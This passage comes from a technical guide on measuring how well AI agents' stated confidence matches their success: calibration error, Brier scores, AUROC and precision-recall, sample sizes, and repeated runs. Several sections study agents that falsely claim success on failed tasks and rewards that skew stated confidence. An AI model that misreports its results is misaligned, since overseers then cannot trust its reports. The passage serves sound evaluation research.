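With a success rate of 95%, an agent that believes an attempt has a 0.9 chance of having succeeded gets its best expected balanced score by stating 0.32. An agent that can't tell its successes from its failures does best by stating 0.5, even though it knows that it nearly always succeeds. The balanced score is therefore a poor training reward and a poor measure of whether a stated percentage can be taken literally. Reporting the separate averages for successes and failures, along with the success rate, gives the same information without encouraging either use.

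### Separate scores by difficulty

Evaluators can also group the tasks by difficulty and score each group separately. If a new workload contains the same kinds of easy and hard tasks in different proportions, each group's score should stay about the same. The overall Brier score is then the average of the groups' scores, weighted by the number of attempts in each. ECE and AUROC can't be combined this way, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another when ECE is computed over all the tasks, and AUROC also depends on pairs of attempts from different groups.

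GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues found that all models succeeded less often at the harder levels, and that calibration and discrimination got modestly worse on average, though models varied considerably. One would expect calibration to worsen even for an agent that judged hard questions as well as easy ones but failed them more often. The drop in discrimination is more informative, since a lower success rate doesn't by itself lower AUROC.

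The difficulty labels must be independent of the tested agent's results. If an evaluator labeled every task the agent solved as easy and every task it failed as hard, the success rate would be 1 in the easy stratum and 0 in the hard one. AUROC would be undefined in both, and the agent that always states 1 would get a perfect ECE on the easy stratum and the worst possible ECE on the hard one. Even with independent labels, a stronger agent will succeed more often within each stratum, so stratifying removes differences between task sets but not differences in skill. Each score is also based on fewer attempts.

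### Precision-recall curves

A company whose agent rarely fails may want to know how much checking it takes to find the failures. Suppose a reviewer checks the attempts with the lowest confidence first. With failure as the class to detect, recall is the share of all failures that the reviewer finds, and precision is the share of checked attempts that are failures. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the reviewer checks more attempts.

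The table gives the results when the reviewer checks only the attempts on which agent C states 0.1. Average precision approximates the area under the whole precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

| Success rate | Recall | Precision | Average precision | Average precision ÷ failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 90% | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 75% | 60% | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 75% | 24% | 0.19 | 3.9 |

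At a success rate of 95%, about three of every four checks are of work that was fine. The AUROC doesn't reflect this, since it is 0.8125 in every row. This is the best argument for using precision-recall curves when failures are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) for the usual version of the argument, which is that the more common class can dominate AUROC, so even a large improvement in finding rare cases may hardly change it.

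AUPRC is harder to compare across task sets, however. If an agent's confidence is uninformative, its precision equals the failure rate at any recall, so its expected AUPRC is also the failure rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* therefore divides AUPRC by the failure rate. The normalized scores are still hard to compare, because their maximum is 1 divided by the failure rate, which is 1.7 when 60% of attempts fail and 20 when 5% do. In the table, agent C's pattern of confidence stays the same, but its average precision falls and the normalized version rises as the tasks get easier.

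The area also depends on which outcome is being detected. *STEP* (2026) reports one area for detecting correct predictions and another for detecting errors. At a success rate of 95%, random confidence would score about 0.95 for correct predictions and 0.05 for errors.

*meval* also implements precision-recall-gain curves, proposed by Flach and colleagues, which rescale both axes using the base rate. If f is the failure rate, the gain in precision is (precision − f) / ((1 − f) × precision). This equals 0.83 for agent C in all three rows. The gain in recall still changes with the failure rate, so the curve does too.

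### The objection to AUPRC

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is no reason to prefer AUPRC. Draw a failure at random. Let u be the share of successes with even lower confidence, and r the share of all attempts with lower confidence. Ignoring ties, their first theorem then becomes

AUROC = 1 − E[u]

AUPRC = 1 − s × E[u / r]

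where E is the average over failures. Apart from the success rate, which is fixed for a given set of outcomes, the only difference is the division by r. Since r is small for the failures with the lowest confidence, ranking errors there count for more in AUPRC.

If ten attempts are ranked from least to most confident and only the second and ninth failed, AUROC is 0.5. Swapping the first two attempts, or the eighth and ninth, correctly moves one failure ahead of one success and raises AUROC to 0.5625. But the first swap raises average precision by 0.25, and the second by only 0.014.

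The choice between AUPRC and AUROC depends on which errors matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and only the top-ranked cases will get attention, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs. AUPRC would therefore suit a company that can check only a handful of an agent's most doubtful attempts. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and also when missed cases do serious harm. When missed cases do serious harm, AUROC is better than AUPRC but still flawed, because it gives no extra weight to failures that an agent reports with high confidence, which a reviewer is most likely to miss. The AURC does give them extra weight, as does AUPRC when success is the class to detect.

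Their third theorem concerns groups with different base rates. If one group has very few positive cases and the model is calibrated on it, the single correction that improves AUPRC most will almost always be in the other group. Choosing a model by AUPRC could therefore reward better detection of agents' failures on hard tasks, where they are common, and neglect the rare failures on easy tasks. In simulations with positive rates of 5% and 1%, optimizing AUPRC favored the 5% group, and in one version the 1% group's AUROC fell. On four real datasets, where the base rates differed less, the effect was mild and the results were mixed.

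McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation. The source the others cited most often argued only that the curve could be more informative than the ROC curve, and made no such claim about the area under it. McDermott and colleagues don't object to showing the curve to people who will use a model.

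*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) takes a similar view of the area under the curve. The guide explains that AUPRC tends to be lower than AUROC on imbalanced data because the two measure different things, not because AUROC overestimates performance. It also warns against confusing how rare an outcome is with how bad it is to miss. But it says the curves themselves add little useful information to the summary measures.

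Precision and recall at the threshold an agent's operator plans to use are more helpful to the operator than the area under either curve. An AUROC of 0.8125 doesn't show whether finding three quarters of the failures means checking half of all the work or less than a sixth of it.

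## Small evaluation sets: how much a score from 100 tasks can show

Agent C has an ECE of 0 because exactly 35 of its 50 attempts at 0.7 succeed, and exactly 5 of its 50 at 0.1. If it attempted another 100 tasks of the same kind, it might by chance succeed on 32 and 7 instead. Its ECE would then be 0.05, though its calibration had not changed. People usually evaluate an agent to learn about tasks it hasn't attempted yet, so they need to know how far chance could have moved each score. Chance moves a Brier score or an AUROC up about as often as down, but it pushes the ECE of a well-calibrated agent upward.

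### Why a perfectly calibrated agent can have an ECE of 0.10

If an agent makes n attempts in a bin where its true chance of success is p, the observed success rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 tasks spread evenly over ten bins, n is 10, so at p = 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.158. A normally distributed quantity is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean, so the gap in such a bin averages about 0.126 even when the true gap is 0. These chance gaps don't cancel across bins, because ECE averages their absolute values.

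For all the bins together, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated agent is roughly

0.8 × √(number of bins / number of tasks) × average of √(p(1 − p))

The last factor is about 0.4 if the bins cover the whole scale, which gives 0.10. The factor is 0.5 if all the confidences are near 0.5 and the evaluator uses ten narrow bins there, which gives 0.13. Because of the square root, reducing the figure from 0.10 to 0.01 takes 10,000 tasks.

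Kängsepp and colleagues view a binned ECE as a curve fitted to the test results. They treat this bias as overfitting, because the curve fits random variation as well as the agent's real errors.

The bias is smaller in many agent studies for two reasons. First, agents that state only a few round numbers fill fewer bins. Agent C, which fills two, would average an ECE of about 0.04 on new sets of 100 tasks. Second, the bias shrinks when the true gaps are large. If an agent is really 0.3 too confident in a bin, chance makes the observed gap a little larger or smaller but hardly ever reverses it, so the average stays close to 0.3. Chance alone can explain an ECE of 0.08 on 100 tasks, but not the ECEs of 0.3 and more that several studies found in overconfident agents.

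An evaluator can use simulation to estimate the expected calibration error (ECE) that a particular agent would get by chance if it were perfectly calibrated. The evaluator keeps the agent's stated confidences, draws each outcome at random with the stated probability of success, computes the ECE, and repeats the draws and calculation a thousand times. If the agent's actual ECE falls well within the simulated range, the data don't show that the agent is miscalibrated.

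### Correcting the squared error

The bias is easier to remove from squared gaps. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, analyze a correction that meteorologists had proposed in 2012. In the notation used for ECE earlier, it is

Σ (n_b / N) × [(conf_b − succ_b)² − succ_b(1 − succ_b) / (n_b − 1)]

The subtracted term estimates how much chance alone adds to the squared gap in each bin. For agent B, the correction lowers the squared error only slightly, from 0.2425 to 0.239. For agent C, the corrected value is −0.003, because the gaps between C's confidences and its success rates are smaller than chance alone would typically produce. A true squared error can't be negative, so an evaluator would report 0.

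Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction also reduces the amount of data needed. To estimate the squared error within 50% of its true value, the uncorrected method needs a sample roughly proportional to the number of bins, while the corrected method needs one roughly proportional to the square root of that number. The proof assumes that no bin is nearly empty. They also propose a correction for ordinary ECE that worked well on image classifiers, but they give no proof for it.

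Neither correction fixes the opposite bias, which arises when errors within a bin cancel out. On 25,000 ImageNet pictures, a classifier's estimated calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. An evaluator with 100 tasks can't use many bins to look for such errors, because each bin would hold only a few attempts.

### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

Many researchers use the bootstrap to put error bars on calibration scores. They draw 100 attempts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recompute the score, and repeat the process many times. They use the spread of the resulting scores to estimate how much the score would vary with new data.

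With ECE, each resample keeps the chance gaps in the original data and adds new ones. This roughly doubles the variance of each bin's gap, so if a perfectly calibrated agent had a measured ECE of 0.10, its resamples would average about 0.10 × √2, or 0.14. An interval drawn from these resamples is centered further from the true value of 0 than the original score is. Subtracting this 0.04 increase as an estimate of the bias would still leave an ECE of 0.06.

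In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with 100 data points and found that, for models with little calibration error, 90% bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less than 90% of the time. For every pair of attempts in a bin, their method multiplies the two attempts' differences between outcome and confidence. Chance errors on separate attempts are independent, so these products average out to the true squared gap.

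The chance error in this estimate shrinks faster with more data when the model is calibrated than when it isn't, and nobody knows beforehand which case applies. Sun and colleagues therefore build their confidence interval from both cases and include 0 whenever the estimate is small enough. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval for calibration error ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration. Their interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, so it didn't rule out perfect calibration.

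They also tested four open language models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, using the confidence each model stated. With 20 bins, the ordinary ECEs were 0.37, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.07. Only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated model would get 0.14 by chance if its confidences were spread evenly over 20 bins, though real models' confidences rarely are. The other three models may still be miscalibrated, since an interval that includes 0 can also include errors large enough to matter.

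The theory behind the interval assumes that confidences cover the whole scale, but some agents repeat a few round numbers. For those agents, a simpler method is to put an interval on the success rate at each number. Agent B succeeded on 35 of the 50 attempts where it stated a confidence of 0.95. An exact 95% interval for that success rate is 55% to 82%, so the stated confidence is clearly too high.

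### The Brier score and AUROC

A Brier score is an average over attempts, so it has no such bias. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the squared differences divided by √N, and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Agent C's score is 0.15 ± 0.04. In Murphy's decomposition, reliability is biased upward like any squared calibration error, but resolution, which is subtracted, is biased upward by almost the same amount, so the two biases nearly cancel in the total.

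The precision of an AUROC depends on how many successes and failures there are, and mostly on whichever is scarcer. A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error (SE) for n₁ successes, n₀ failures and a true AUROC of A:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random successes both outrank one random failure. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random success outranks two random failures. For a true AUROC of 0.60, the formula gives these 95% half-widths:

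| Successes | Failures | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 78 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 22 | 780 | 0.13 |
| 220 | 78 | 0.07 |

In the first row, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.74, so we can't rule out that the agent's confidence fails to distinguish its successes from its failures. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro had the same number of successes as in this row, which is why its AUROCs there are so uncertain. Adding 702 failures barely narrows the interval, but adding 198 successes halves its width.

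The DeLong method estimates the standard error from the data and handles ties. For each success, find the share of failures that it outranks, counting ties as half. For each failure, find the share of successes that outrank it. Both sets of shares average to the AUROC, and

SE² = variance of the successes' shares / n₁ + variance of the failures' shares / n₀

Counting ties as half, each of Agent C's 35 successes at 0.7 scores above 0.875 of the failures, and each of its 5 successes at 0.1 scores above 0.375 of them. Each failure at 0.7 scores below 0.4375 of the successes, and each failure at 0.1 scores below 0.9375 of them. The DeLong method uses the spread of these shares to calculate a standard error, here 0.039, so the AUROC is 0.81 ± 0.08 at 95% confidence. Barkan and colleagues used this method for the AUROCs in their coding and contract experiments. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which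 ignores ties, gives ± 0.09.

### When an agent makes no false claims

An agent that succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks has only five failures on which it could falsely claim success. If it admits all five, its observed rate of false claims per failed attempt is 0%. If its true rate is r, the chance of five honest reports in a row is (1 − r)⁵, which falls to 5% when r is 45%. So the data are compatible, at the one-sided 95% level, with an agent that misreports almost half its failures. After 30 failures without a false claim, the upper limit on the true rate is about 10%.

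The usual normal approximation fails when the observed rate r is 0 or 1, because its standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), is then 0 and the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, is also inaccurate in less extreme cases. In simulations of thousands of evaluations with known success rates, its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

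Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common software includes, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. They find the exact Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary. For five failures, all honestly reported, the exact method gives the upper limit of 45% above, while the Bayesian limit is 39%. The choice of method matters little for agent C, which makes 15 false claims in 60 failures. Its exact 95% interval is 15% to 38%, and its Wilson interval is 16% to 37%. For a promise that an agent rarely misreports failure, the exact method seems worth using despite its wider interval, because it guarantees the stated level of confidence whatever the true rate is.

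The same intervals apply to the share of success claims that are false, with n as the number of success claims. Barkan and colleagues used exact intervals for the hit and false alarm rates in their contract experiment, then combined the endpoints of those intervals to get cautious limits on profit.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose agent X makes false success claims on 20 of 100 tasks and agent Y on 12. Treated as separate samples, the difference is 8 ± 10 percentage points, which could be chance. But if both agents attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can look at the tasks where only one made a false claim. Suppose both made false claims on 11 tasks, only X on nine and only Y on one. If the two were equally prone to false claims, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence that Y makes fewer false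 claims.

Miller (2024) explains the gain in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both agents, and subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task removes this shared variation. Miller recommends this comparison for any score that is an average over questions, including the Brier score. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes intervals and tests of this kind from a table of results per task, and corrects for the extra false positives that come from comparing many models.

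The DeLong method also has a paired version for comparing two sets of confidences about the same attempts, such as two reviewers' estimates for one set of repairs. It compares the two shares for each attempt. This version doesn't apply when two agents each do their own work, because they succeed on different tasks. An evaluator can instead resample the tasks, compute both agents' AUROCs in each resample and look at the spread of the difference. Bootstrap intervals can be somewhat too narrow in small samples, but AUROC has no upward bias that resampling could make worse.

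### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Running an agent several times on each task produces more attempts, but they carry less information than the same number of attempts at new tasks. If an agent always fails a certain task, the second run adds nothing. The intraclass correlation measures how much runs at the same task resemble each other. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, so it is 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent and 1 if all runs at a task end the same way. For n tasks with T runs each and a correlation of ρ,

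effective number of attempts = nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

The Princeton evaluations of tau-bench included five runs of each of 26 tasks. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, these 130 attempts are equivalent to 130/3, or about 43, independent attempts. Ten runs per task would raise that only to about 47, and no number of runs would raise it above 52. Doubling the number of tasks, with five runs each, would raise it to about 87.

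Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA. They derive the same advice, to spread a fixed number of runs over as many different tasks as possible. But their formula for the standard error of an overall success rate treats every run as independent, which Miller specifically warns against. In their data for GAIA's 26 hardest questions, GPT-5 with search succeeded in 44.2% of runs, with 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.63. The formula gives an interval of ± 2 percentage points, while allowing for the correlation gives about ± 15.

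The correction can also change how we interpret calibration results. GPT-5.5 had an ECE of 0.11 on Princeton's 26 tasks. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence exceeded its success rate by the same 0.11, and its Brier score of 0.16 implies that the differences between confidence and outcome have a standard deviation of about 0.38. With 130 independent attempts, this gap would be 0.11 ± 0.07. With 43 independent attempts, it is 0.11 ± 0.12, a range that barely includes zero, so perfect calibration remains possible.

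Tosato's OverclaimBench is even more clustered, because most models' 100 runs came from only five scenarios. If runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the 100 runs would be worth about 21 independent ones. That smaller number applies when predicting how often a model overclaims in other kinds of work, but someone who cares only about those five scenarios can count every run.

Miller gives a standard error that allows for clusters and works for any score that is an average. The evaluator sums the deviations from the overall average within each task, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of attempts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the result was three times the ordinary standard error. For AUROC, the evaluator can resample whole tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together. Bowyer and colleagues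 found that clustered standard errors are still too small when data are scarce, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave correct intervals. Any interval based on 26 tasks is therefore approximate.

Repeated runs are still needed to test whether confidence separates successes from failures at the same task, though five runs per task give little data for this. They also show how much a score varies when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and each agent's best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

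The variation between the ten runs understates the uncertainty about new tasks, because every run used the same 500 tasks. One agent averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. If the tasks are a random sample of a larger population, the standard error of a single run is 2.1 points.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its output, does not solve this problem. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied at temperature 0, where output should in theory be the same every time, and that the score of the agent just mentioned fell to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because doing so changes the behavior being studied.

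### How many tasks are enough?

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference of δ between two agents' average scores:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the agents' expected scores. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each agent's score across runs of the same task, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per task.

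In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' scores, but the variance it uses, 1/9, matches a correlation of one third. A correlation of 0.5 gives a variance of 1/12, and 727 questions are then enough. The example also leaves out randomness between runs. With one pass-or-fail run per task and the same spread of difficulty, the number rises to about 3,600.

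The required sample size is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the difference to be detected, so halving δ quadruples the sample size. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of its 500 tasks, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

The table below assumes independent tasks with one attempt each. The ECE and Brier rows describe a perfectly calibrated agent whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the ECE uses ten bins. The AUROC row assumes a true value of 0.60 and equal numbers of successes and failures. Values after ± are half-widths of 95% intervals, and the limits on false claims are one-sided 95% limits. The last row assumes that on 20% of tasks exactly one of the two agents makes a false claim, and it uses Miller's 80% power and 5% significance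 level.

| | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ECE from chance alone | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | ± 0.05 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.02 | ± 0.01 |
| AUROC | ± 0.16 | ± 0.11 | ± 0.05 | ± 0.02 |
| Highest rate of false claims per failed attempt if none occur, when half of attempts fail | 11% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| The same, when one attempt in ten fails | 45% | 26% | 6% | 1.5% |
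| Smallest detectable difference in false claims per attempt | 18 points | 13 points | 6 points | 3 points |

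## Right on average, wrong on particular tasks

ECE can miss errors in an agent's confidence however many attempts an evaluator collects. Suppose agent F attempts each of 100 tasks many times. It succeeds on 90% of its attempts at 50 of the tasks and on 10% of its attempts at the other 50, and it states a confidence of 0.5 every time. Half of its attempts succeed, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence is 0.4 too low on every easy task and 0.4 too high on every hard one.

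Agent G has the same success rates and states them, giving 0.9 on the easy tasks and 0.1 on the hard ones. Its ECE is also 0. Its pooled AUROC, computed over all attempts, is 0.90, because the success has the higher stated probability in 81% of pairs of a success and a failure, and the two are tied in 18%. But when G attempts an easy task ten times and fails once, it states 0.9 for all ten attempts, so its within-task AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same task, is 0.5.

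A company could use G's numbers to decide which tasks to give the agent, but the numbers wouldn't help anyone pick out the one bad repair among ten finished repairs of the same bug.

### Calibration within groups

Agent F's errors become visible if the evaluator scores easy and hard tasks separately. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define calibration on a group S as follows. Let p_i be the true probability of the outcome for member i, and let S_v be the members of S that receive the prediction v. The predictor is calibrated on S, within a tolerance α, if for every v

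|v − average of p_i over S_v| ≤ α

They were writing about fairness in decisions such as lending. A bank that gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan is perfectly calibrated on that community, but it is unfair to the members who are likely to repay. Agent F similarly gives each of its 100 tasks the average chance of success across all of them.

Multicalibration requires calibration on every group in a chosen family of possibly overlapping groups. For a coding agent, the family might contain every combination of programming language, repository and length of instructions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow any sufficiently large group that a limited computation, such as a small decision tree, can pick out from the data available in advance. They don't require calibration on every possible group, because that would take essentially perfect predictions,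 which nobody can learn from a small sample. The family can still be large, because the number of examples their algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Making an existing predictor multicalibrated also need not increase its squared error.

An auditor has to be able to identify the groups without knowing the outcomes. Otherwise, the auditor can always find a set of tasks on which the agent did better than it predicted, for example by listing the agent's successes. Such a set may show that the agent overlooked something, or only that it was lucky.

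### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measure how much the true probabilities differ among cases that receive the same confidence. They call this the grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probability at each stated confidence, averaged over all cases, and the full score is

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

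The calibration loss is the reliability term from Murphy's decomposition. Even a forecaster that knows every true probability p still has the irreducible loss, which is the average of p(1 − p).

Agent F's Brier score is 0 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and agent G's is 0 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Murphy's decomposition attributes all of F's 0.25 to uncertainty, as if each outcome were a coin toss, but 0.16 of it is grouping loss, which a better forecaster could remove. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from the best possible probabilities or from poor ones. Agent C from the shared example has that score, and its 100 outcomes alone are not enough to tell which kind of probabilities it gave.

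How much of the loss is irreducible depends on the information available. G's 0.09 is irreducible before the work starts. Afterward, if the finished work determines whether it passes, the true probability of passing is 0 or 1, so the whole 0.09 is grouping loss. An agent could avoid that loss by checking its work properly.

Nobody observes the true probabilities, but evaluators can find a lower limit on the grouping loss by dividing attempts with the same confidence into subgroups. Suppose agent C's 50 attempts at 0.7 consist of 25 Python tasks, of which 23 succeed, and 25 Java tasks, of which 12 succeed. The success rates are 92% and 48%, each 0.22 from the overall 70%, so the variance between the subgroups is 0.22², or about 0.048. Chance differences between subgroups inflate this figure. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct it by subtracting

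Σ (n_j / n) × μ_j(1 − μ_j) / (n_j − 1) − μ(1 − μ) / (n − 1)

where n_j and μ_j are the size and success rate of subgroup j, and n and μ are those of all attempts at that confidence. Here the correction is 0.002, which leaves 0.046. Differences among the Python tasks or among the Java tasks could make the true loss larger.

To find good subgroups, they fit a decision tree to half of the data, then measure success rates on the other half. Using the same half for both would make chance differences between subgroups look real. They recommend about a dozen cases per subgroup, so an evaluation of 100 attempts at several confidence levels has enough data for only a few subgroups.

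Recalibration cannot separate F's tasks any more than it can agent A's, so it does not remove grouping loss. Grouping loss also remained after recalibration in real classifiers tested on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. One recalibrated network was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss on the ordinary ImageNet photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics absent from its training, but not on familiar ones. These systems were not agents, but the results suggest checking calibration separately for each group of tasks when an agent takes on unfamiliar work.

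### Estimating a task's success rate from repeated runs

An evaluator can also treat each task as a group of its own. One run shows only a success or a failure, so estimating the task's success probability p takes several runs. With K runs, the observed success rate p̂ has a variance of p(1 − p)/K, and that noise adds to the apparent error of the agent's confidence. Subtracting an estimate of it gives, as an average over tasks,

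per-task squared error = average of [(c − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (K − 1)]

where c is the confidence the agent states for the task before starting. With five runs per task, the uncorrected error averages 0.178 for agent F and 0.018 for agent G, although G is right about every task. The corrected error averages 0.16 and 0.

Two runs per task are enough. The formula then equals (c − y₁)(c − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the two outcomes. For agent F, this product is 0.25 on the 82% of tasks where both runs succeed or both fail, and −0.25 on the rest. Over 100 tasks, the average would be 0.16 ± 0.04 at 95% confidence. So 200 attempts are enough to show that F's confidence is typically off by about 0.4, although two runs provide very little information about any single task.

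The same problem arises in medicine, where experts often disagree about a diagnosis. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, 2020) uses several experts' labels per case to correct calibration measures for the noise this disagreement causes.

This correction does not suit confidence stated after the work, which should reflect whether that attempt succeeded, not how often the agent succeeds at the task. The difference matters because agents often succeed in some runs of a task and fail in others. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and computed outcome consistency as the average of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The measure is 1 if every run of a task ends the same way, and it was low for all 15 models. The true values are probably even lower, because the measure does not correct for noise. With five runs per task, an agent whose results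 were coin tosses would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues' AUROC nevertheless compares successes with failures from any task, so a high value could come from an agent like G.

### Four AUROCs from the same runs

Hathidara measured how well an agent recognizes hard tasks and, separately, how well it can tell when an attempt is going wrong. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

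A step from a successful attempt may have a higher confidence than one from a failed attempt because its task is easier, because the attempt is going better, or because the two steps come at different points in their runs. Hathidara computed four AUROCs that remove these explanations in turn:

- Pooled AUROC compares every step of every successful attempt with every step of every failed one.
- Between-task AUROC first replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks count.
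- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over tasks that have both.
- Depth-matched within-task AUROC also requires both steps to have the same step number.

A baseline that scores each step only by its number, with earlier steps scored higher, shows why the last restriction matters. Failed attempts usually ran longer than successful ones, so late steps mostly belonged to failures. Over all steps, the baseline had a pooled AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent's confidence. On the first three steps, the baseline fell to 0.499, no better than chance, while the agent's confidence still had 0.689.

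Hathidara then trained the agent by reinforcement learning with four versions of a reward for accurate confidence, all based on the Brier score. The table gives results on 128 new tasks. A gain over the untrained agent on the same tasks counts as clear if its 95% interval lies entirely above zero.

| AUROC | Steps | Untrained | Trained, four rewards | Rewards with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
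| Pooled | All | 0.740 | 0.742 to 0.799 | 1 |
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 | 4 |
| Between-task | First three | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 | 1 |
| Within-task | First three | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 | 0 |
| Depth-matched within-task | All | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 | 0 |

Hathidara chose within-task AUROC on the first three steps as the main test in advance, and none of the four rewards passed it. On tasks that had both successes and failures before training and again after it, AUROC fell by 0.026 to 0.092 with every reward. Only 7 to 13 tasks met that condition, so the estimates are rough, but the upper ends of the intervals were all near +0.06, which makes a large improvement unlikely. One reward scored 0.127 higher than a control that rewarded only the correct answer format, but that comparison used only five tasks.

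The agent learned to recognize difficult tasks sooner. In a separate check with randomness turned off, the untrained agent stated 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks, just as agent F would. Training raised the pooled AUROC at the first step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, but the within-task AUROC at that step stayed at chance. Hathidara traces this to the training method, which ran six attempts at each task. When all six ended the same way, the agent had no contrast between good and bad attempts to learn from, and training moved its confidence in that task toward the shared outcome.

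Even the gain between tasks had limited practical value. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But a user who let the agent attempt only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence would have seen no improvement, because the untrained agent's average confidence over the first three steps already ranked whole tasks about as well.

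### How much of the better calibration was the success rate

The trained agents' calibration improved far more than their ranking. Their ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Before training, average confidence was 0.475, although only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. (About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts had more steps.) After training, average confidence was between 0.08 and 0.16. Hathidara concludes that much of the improvement came from the agent learning the base rate.

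Over all steps, the trained agents' confidence was little more informative than a constant forecast equal to the share of successful steps. Their Brier scores fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but the constant forecast would also score between about 0.044 and 0.054. In the first three steps, the agents did slightly better than a constant forecast, scoring 0.137 to 0.157 compared with 0.15 to 0.16.

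Some of the remaining ECE may come from the reward. One version added 0.4c(1 − c) to the Brier reward, where c is the agent's stated confidence, to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. Under this reward, an agent that believes its chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4. At p = 0.057 this is 0.18, and the agent trained with this reward stated 0.16 on average.

Hathidara also compared six forms of reward, this time by training on recorded runs from WebShop, a simulated online store.

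| Reward for confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spherical (proper) | 0.882 |
| Brier (proper) | 0.864 |
| Ranking | 0.845 |
| Absolute difference | 0.839 |
| Logarithmic (proper) | 0.828 |
| Decision | 0.820 |
| None, task reward only | 0.559 |
| Untrained | 0.502 |

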